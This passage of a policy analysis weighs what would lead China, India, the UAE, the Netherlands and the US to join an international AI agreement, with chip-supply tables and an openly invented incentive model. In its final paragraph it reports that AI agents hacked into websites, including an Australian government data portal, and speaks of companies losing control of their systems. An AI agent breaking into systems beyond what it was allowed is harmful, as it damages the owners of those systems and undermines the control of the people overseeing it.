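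China seems willing to accept other countries' rules if the benefits are large and it gets a vote. It spent fifteen years negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization and has applied to join two Pacific trade agreements that other countries founded. People who favour the second view also think that China prefers institutions it leads, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, but this record makes that argument only partly convincing.

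Four developments would help to show which reading is closer to the truth.

| Development | If dependence gives leverage | If self-sufficiency comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's foreign memory runs out | Beijing admits the H200s waiting in Hong Kong | The chips stay there, even as Chinese companies run short |
| Chinese laboratories switch to Chinese chips | Their models fall well over three months behind | The gap stays roughly the same |
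| Members offer chips for a specific limit on AI | Beijing bargains over the terms | Beijing refuses to connect the two |
| The United States proposes incident reporting with penalties | China accepts it in a bilateral deal | China agrees only to talks, or moves the subject to its own organization |

The offer of chips in exchange for a limit would be the most informative, and the United States would lose very little if China refused. It could, for example, offer 100,000 Blackwell chips for advance notice of every Chinese training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

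The evidence so far suggests that the leverage is real but temporary. China's government is already giving up a lot of computing power to end it sooner.

### When Chinese chips would change the answer

Suppose China wants 10 million H100-equivalents a year. If it joined, members would sell it whatever it couldn't make, and each million it imported would be worth 2 points. It would also gain 6 points from avoiding penalties and 4 from extra safety, but lose 24 by complying. These values are invented, but the output figures for 2026, 2028 and 2030 come from Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei.

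| Situation | Huawei's yearly output | Imports | Value of chip access | Net result of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 million | 9.1 million | 18 | 4 |
| 2028 | 1 million | 9 million | 18 | 4 |
| Tipping point | 3 million | 7 million | 14 | 0 |
| Value of access halves | 5.5 million | 4.5 million | 9 | −5 |
| 2030, if Chinese memory production grows very fast | 15 million | None | 0 | −14 |

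China would gain 4 by joining, but that gain would disappear if chip access lost about a fifth of its value. If access lost half its value, joining would leave China with a loss of 5. If Huawei's output grew at a steady rate between 2028 and 2030, it would pass both 3 million and 5.5 million a year during 2029. In that case, members would have about two years from now to reach a deal.

The 2030 figure is optimistic for China because it assumes that Chinese memory makers expand faster than in most forecasts, so the tipping point could come later. Chinese demand for chips may also grow. If China wanted 20 million a year by the time Huawei could make 5.5 million, it would still need 14.5 million from abroad, and chip access would be worth 29.

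A strict agreement could make chips a weaker incentive for China to join. If China could no longer train frontier models, it would need fewer chips, so they would be worth less to it as soon as it joined. Members that rely on chips to recruit China would do better with a limit that still allows plenty of useful work, such as running existing models for hospitals and factories.

### India, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands

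India has a vast number of engineers and AI users but no frontier developer and no factory for the most advanced chips. It has signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. Joining would mostly mean giving up plans rather than existing projects, so C is low at present. Cheap computing power for its universities and companies would be a useful offer.

Status might matter just as much. India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than accept a lower rank than the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agreement that gave the United States and China permanent control of the limits would probably provoke the same objection. Members could offer other states a council seat without giving up any chips, but they would have to share control.

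The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but relies on American companies for chips. It has signed the same two declarations as India. Its approved buyers already import advanced chips without a licence, so an offer of chips would give it almost no further reason to join. Threatening to cut off those chips would be a penalty, and members could raise the threat when the Emirati company G42's approval expires in April 2027. November's new licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries shows how quickly a supplier can tighten its terms.

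Among European states, the Netherlands could contribute the most to an agreement, because ASML is the only maker of the machines that SMIC lacks. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, so a training limit would affect it little. Its main loss would be ASML's sales to non-members, especially China. It has not signed the San Francisco Declaration.

The Dutch government would gain little from more chips. It would probably care more about a promise that other members would share ASML's losses, and about access to AI models that an American official couldn't end overnight, as one did in June 2026. It could decide on ASML's export licences itself, but only the EU could impose a tariff on non-members.

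### What would bring in the United States

If middle powers, or China and its partners, founded the agreement, they would have little to sell to the United States. American companies already have the best models and most of the world's AI computing power.

The founders could threaten to cut Nvidia off from the Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory it needs. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so they would be taking an enormous risk by joining such a threat.

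China has fewer such worries, and it has already used this kind of pressure on the United States. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the White House was still negotiating to restore shipments a year later. The pressure led to talks and perhaps lower tariffs, but no American concession on international AI rules, which Trump still opposes.

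China's strongest offer to the United States is a limit on its own models. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are already used in cyberattacks. A limit that American inspectors could check would address the same danger. If China promised to observe it for as long as the United States observed its own, American membership would secure Chinese restraint and R would be much larger. The offer would fail if the United States thought China would cheat, or if it was confident of staying ahead without a deal.

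American AI companies with many customers in member states could also change the politics, as chemical manufacturers did over the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even then, a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Republican losses in November's elections may make Congress friendlier to AI rules, but no party has that many seats. A president could instead declare that the United States would follow the rules as an adherent, which could happen much faster but would be equally quick for the next president to reverse.

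### The candidates compared

In this table, "measured" means that public records or counts support the entry, "estimated" means that it is based on a model or a reasoned judgement, and "unknown" means that nobody has a good basis for a figure.

| State | Access (A) | Penalties avoided (P) | Extra safety (R) | Cost (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Large but shrinking, estimated | Tighter controls on chips and trade, unknown | Possible American restraint, unknown | A programme about three months behind, estimated |
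| India | Cheap computing power, unknown | Lost sales of AI services, unknown | Small, estimated | Small for now, estimated |
| United Arab Emirates | Almost none while licence-free imports continue, measured | Loss of those imports, unknown | Small, estimated | Its plans for a large AI industry, unknown |
| Netherlands | Dependable access to models, unknown | Small, because members need ASML, estimated | Large for its size, through ASML, estimated | ASML's lost sales, unknown |
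| United States | Small, estimated | Loss of foreign chip supplies, unknown | Possible Chinese restraint, unknown | The largest of the five, estimated |

Only one of the twenty entries is measured, and even that one records current import rules rather than a monetary value. India and the Emirates look easiest to recruit, if suppliers stop selling chips freely to non-members. Whether China and the United States would join depends on R, which can't be determined from trade statistics.

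### When fear of a shared danger outweighs trade

China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year. Suppose its leaders believed that a race to superintelligence might cause a catastrophe costing them one year's output, and that joining an agreement would reduce the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point. Joining would then be worth $20 billion to them in safety alone. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost slightly more, about $22.5 billion, at the mainland's unofficial price of roughly $37,500 per chip in the autumn of 2025. If joining reduced the chance by a full percentage point, it would be worth $200 billion, far more than members are likely to offer in chips.

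Trade incentives are limited, because no state can lose more than its trade or gain more than the members have to give, but the possible damage from an AI catastrophe has no such limit. A government that took the danger seriously might join without any reward, just as industrial countries would have wanted to ban ozone-destroying chemicals even if no other country had.

Believing that superintelligence would be immensely powerful is not enough to make a government join. The government must also doubt that its own laboratories could control it. Otherwise it would see an agreement as giving up the greatest prize in history, and C would grow as fast as R. It must also believe that its joining would make a difference. If China expected American companies to continue in secret, it would gain almost no safety by stopping, however frightened it was.

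Chinese and American leaders already speak of some shared dangers. Xi wants AI to stay "under human control", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and Bessent wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors. These fears mostly concern misuse and military accidents. They justify hotlines and human control of weapons, but don't require either government to stop its companies from building stronger models.

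Accidents could change this more quickly than negotiations could. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. The new incident channel might help, and could also give both governments the same evidence about how often companies lose control of their systems, which Yuyuan Tantian considers necessary for understanding how the risks develop. Alarming reports would raise R for both governments at once, while years with few serious incidents would give both a reason to lower it.
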